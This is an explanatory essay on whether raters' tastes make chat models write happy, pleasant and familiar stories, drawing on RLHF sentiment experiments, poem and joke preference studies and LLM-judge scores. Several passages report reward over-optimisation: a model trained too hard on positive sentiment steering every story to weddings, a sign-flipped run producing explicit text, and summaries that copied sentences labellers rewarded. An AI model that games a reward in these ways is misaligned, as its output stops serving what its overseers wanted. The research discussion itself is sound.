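In one excerpt, three people who want to help frightened villagers walk up to a police station counter, where a constable is studying papers. The original model continued with lines such as "Hello, can I help you?" In all three of the trained model's sample continuations, a policeman smiles at the visitors, and in one his eyes twinkle as he listens.

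Two labellers chose the same continuation only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. The researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time. But random disagreements tend to cancel out over thousands of choices, so the reward model can still learn whatever tendency the labellers share. The people who rate a chat model's stories could likewise disagree about most of them and still push the model steadily in one direction.

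The change in each word's probability can also be small. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty until the divergence between the trained model and the original was about 10, which made a typical continuation about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely under the trained model as under the original. Over a continuation's 24 tokens, that is a factor of only about 1.5 per token.

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, reportedly recalled a more extreme case, in which OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model steered every story to a wedding party, whatever the opening. The transition was usually plausible, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. The account is second-hand and includes no data. Christiano's explanation was that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and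 probably classified weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. If so, a model can keep returning to a stock scene even though no rater is especially fond of it.

Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to reward happiness. Raters of chat models usually have a broader task, such as picking the more helpful answer, so the experiment does not show what those raters would choose.

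### Poems that people find pleasant

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked people about their preferences without telling them to favor a particular mood. They compared the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 with two chat models built on it, Meta's Llama-Instruct and one trained with the open Tulu 3 recipe. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones.

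Online annotators then compared the poems in pairs, judging in separate tasks which was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. West and Potts used 720 of these comparisons to rank the 15 poems on each topic in all three ways. The table shows how many of the four topics each model won.

| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
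| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

West and Potts suggest that chat models may favour pleasantness over originality because people prefer pleasantness. A poem by the chat model Tulu calls coffee "a soothing friend", while one of the base model's coffee poems has neurotransmitters that "go insane". People's preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

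A correlation of 0.34 is modest, but with four sets of 15 poems it would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The correlation with originality is too small to distinguish from zero. A larger concern is that the base model may have written clumsier poems. Its poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. If they were both less pleasant and less competent, readers who cared only about competence would still have seemed to prefer pleasant poems. West and Potts could check this by calculating the correlation within each model's poems, though five poems per topic are too few for a reliable answer.

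Pleasant writing is also not always happy. A gentle poem about a dead grandmother's kitchen could score well on pleasantness, and a four-line poem about the weather has no plot, so it can't have a happy ending. The study provides some evidence that ordinary raters prefer agreeable text, but not that they prefer happy endings.

### A taste for the familiar

Raters may also favour what is familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the sameness in chat models' answers to this typicality bias. They argue that it comes from the preference data and link it to well-established findings in psychology. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes their evidence that raters tend to favour the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when two answers are equally correct. A larger dataset would not remove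 the bias, because even a perfectly accurate reward model would learn it.

To see what this does to a model, suppose raters add a bonus for familiarity to the score:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here q is the score the answer would get otherwise, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( q(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

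The starting model's probabilities now have an exponent greater than one, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose the starting model reconciles the two sisters 60% of the time, and the two endings are otherwise equally good. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the share of reconciliations rises to 69%. If α is 0.3 and β is still 0.1, the exponent is 4, and the share rises to 84%.

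West and Potts found a similar pattern in random numbers. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models chose 7 somewhat more often than other numbers. The chat models chose it much more often, and Llama-Instruct chose it most of the time. People also tend to pick 7.

Typicality bias could explain why GPT-4 used the Man in a Hole plot, the most common arc in human films, even more often than people did. It is a weaker explanation for how few tragedies GPT-4 wrote. In the human film synopses, gradual falls in fortune were 3.3 times as common as gradual rises. An exponent of 2 would raise that ratio to about 11 falls for every rise, but GPT-4 wrote ten rises for every fall. For typicality bias alone to produce that result, GPT-4's starting model must already have given rises a higher probability than falls. That is untested but possible, since a base model is trained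 on much more than film plots.

A preference for familiar text should also make some genres darker. If most ghost stories in the training data end with the ghost winning, it would favour that ending over a peaceful reconciliation. GPT-4's cheerful version of a horror film therefore needs another explanation.

Typicality bias is a better explanation for repetition. It could partly explain the lighthouse keepers and the loss of variety in OLMo's plots during DPO. But training does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

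Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy could also help separate the two tastes. Instead of asking a model for one answer, the user asks for several, along with the probability of each. Researchers could request five endings to the sisters' story this way. If the sisters stay estranged in some of them, the model's single answer may have been cheerful because a happy ending was the most typical. If all five endings are different but happy, typicality is unlikely to be the whole reason.

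### Harsh jokes

People with a general taste for tame writing should also prefer tame jokes. But Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Undermines Safety*, found that harmful jokes tend to score as funnier.

Six open models completed 10,000 jokes. The setups were neutral but came from Reddit jokes that relied on stereotypes, so the models could complete them offensively. One automatic scorer, trained on Reddit users' votes, gave jokes without stereotypes an average score of 0.834 and strongly stereotypical ones 0.891, about 7% higher. The other scorer, a language model, labelled each joke as not funny, amusing or hilarious. It labelled 62% of the non-toxic jokes "hilarious", compared with 91% of the mildly toxic ones and 83% of the severely toxic ones.

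The evidence from people is weaker. Dogra and colleagues also looked at satirical headlines that human readers had already rated. Among GPT-4's headlines, 20.5% of those the readers found funny contained stereotypes, compared with 9.1% of the rest. These percentages appear to be 8 of 39 headlines and 5 of 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The toxicity scores are hard to interpret because the language model that assigned them also labelled about 82% of the original, serious headlines as toxic.

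The result mainly concerns two automatic scorers, neither of which was a chat assistant's reward model. The Reddit voters had also chosen to visit a joke forum. Even so, the study suggests that a preference for mild writing may not extend to every genre. A rater might reward cruelty in a joke and mark it down in a bedtime story, and a good reward model would learn to do the same.

This also complicates the explanation for the bland jokes that comedians got from ChatGPT and Bard in 2023. If those models' raters rated harsh jokes as highly as the two scorers did, their taste cannot have made the jokes so mild, and harmlessness training is a better candidate. The open models in Dogra and colleagues' study were far less restrained. OLMo 2 13B produced stereotypes in 61% of its jokes, and in 52% when told not to be offensive.

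### What LLM judges reward

Language models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, judges EQ-Bench's creative writing test. It scores each story on 22 criteria, including prose quality, emotional complexity and how well the story follows its instructions. Sui and colleagues compared its 0-to-100 scores with their own measure of tension, the share of predicted endings that turn out to be wrong.

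| Stories | EQ-Bench score | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.9 | 61.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 60.6% |
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 76.5% |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 60.9 | 69.3% |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 45.8 | 65.6% |

The judge has some ability to recognize good fiction, since it ranked professional fiction well above both amateur collections. But it also ranked stories from all three models above those from *The New Yorker*. Sui and colleagues find it implausible that stories written in one attempt are better than stories that professionals revised over months and editors then selected. They note that none of the 22 criteria covers tension. The *New Yorker* stories were also not written to the benchmark's prompts, which may have lowered their scores for following instructions.

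The judge's scores seem to depend little on tension. GPT-5.2 had both the highest score and the most tension of the three models. When Sui and colleagues used detailed plans to make models' stories less predictable, the stories kept their high EQ-Bench scores. Training on such a judge would not directly remove suspense, but it would do little to preserve it if the other criteria favoured clear and complete stories.

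Sui and colleagues suspect that LLM judges also favour writing like their own, with flat emotions and neat resolutions. A preference for its own model family cannot fully explain the Claude judge's scores, because it rated GPT-5.2 highest. The researchers also say that LLM judges tend to reward obvious signs of drama, such as urgent language and named emotions. This may reflect a preference for writing that spells everything out, but not one for calm prose.

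Published tests of whether chat assistants' reward models prefer happy stories are hard to find. In the closest results, Anthropic's early preference training made a model's text more positive, but the reward model in Krasitskii and colleagues' experiments with summaries suppressed emotional words more than it encouraged them.

Researchers could test this without training a model. They could write a happy and an unhappy ending for each of several hundred stories, match the two for length and quality, and score both with several open reward models. If the happy endings scored higher on average, the difference would directly measure the bias that this explanation requires.

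### What readers choose for themselves

Films provide some evidence that audiences sometimes want unhappy endings. Riches to Rags and Oedipus plots, which both end badly, made up about 24% of the human synopses that Tian and colleagues studied, compared with 3% of GPT-4's. Studios generally pay for films they expect people to watch. If raters had the same tastes as film audiences, a model that learned those tastes well would write tragedies much more often than GPT-4 did.

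Film audiences choose what they watch, whereas raters read whatever they are given. Someone who buys a ticket for a horror film wants to be frightened, but the same person might not welcome a story about a drowned child while comparing answers about spreadsheets and pasta sauce. Raters could therefore prefer cheerful stories more strongly at work than in their free time. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by letting raters choose a genre before they compare stories.

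Experienced readers may also have different tastes from the people who usually rate a chat model's answers. Sui's expert-trained model slightly favors unpredictable passages, which is weak evidence of this, since typicality bias pulls ordinary raters toward predictable ones. Experts can also agree about tension, as the five humanities scholars who rated six stories for Sui and colleagues ranked them in fairly similar orders. A developer who wants more suspense could therefore get a usable signal from such readers.

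The usual rating method also cannot record a wish for variety. A reader who would like one story in four to end badly may still pick the happy ending nearly every time she sees it next to a sad one. Her choices will not show that she would be bored by the tenth reconciliation in a row. The reward model scores each story separately, so the tenth reconciliation scores as high as the first. Only the divergence penalty helps preserve variety, and it can be very weak.

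A model can become more uniform than any of its raters would want, so a strong positivity bias in the finished model is poor evidence that its raters strongly preferred happy endings.

### Three reasons for the same choice

The hardest problem for this explanation is that a rater may mark down a grim ending for its mood, its quality or the harm it could do, and the recorded choice does not distinguish between these reasons.

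Even an experiment designed to measure mood can mix it with offensiveness. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. During one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the model towards the lowest-scoring text that was still fluent. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening, because such text scored lower on the happiness scale than text about misery.

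Raters can also appear to prefer happy endings when they are judging quality. Sad endings may be harder to write well, and a starting model may produce tragedies that are melodramatic or confused. Even a rater who loves tragedy would reject most of the ones she reads, and the model would learn to avoid tragedy altogether.

Raters may also use shortcuts. In another part of their study, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize news articles, and it ended up copying whole sentences almost all the time. Labellers preferred its summaries to those written by people for 84% of the articles. The researchers suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. A person rating stories quickly might similarly check that the plot makes sense and reaches an end. An ambiguous ending takes longer to judge, so tidy stories could win even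 among people who don't particularly enjoy them.

Suppose raters score a happy ending 0.5 higher than an unhappy one. That gap could come entirely from their concern about mood, entirely from their concern about harm, or from a mix, such as 0.2 from mood, 0.1 from harm and 0.2 from quality. More comparisons of the same kind would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't show how much each reason contributes. To find that out, researchers would need pairs of stories in which mood, harm and quality favour different endings.

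| Choice | Reason it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The sisters reconcile, over an equally well-written version in which they stay estranged | Mood, since neither ending is harmful |
| The poisoner dies miserably in prison, over a version in which she sails away happy and rich | Disapproval of harm, since the other ending has the happier mood |
| A skilful unhappy ending, over a clumsy happy one | Quality |

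Raters should also score each ending separately for mood, harm and quality, as West and Potts's annotators did for originality and pleasantness. Otherwise, the researchers would have to assume that the raters agreed with them about which endings were equally well written.

The first pair matters most. If β is 0.1, a preference strong enough to explain GPT-4's shortage of falling plots would lead raters to choose the happier story in 59 of 100 comparisons. About 260 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect a preference of that size. If raters chose the estranged sisters about half the time, rater taste would be an unlikely cause of the happy endings, at least for stories like this one.
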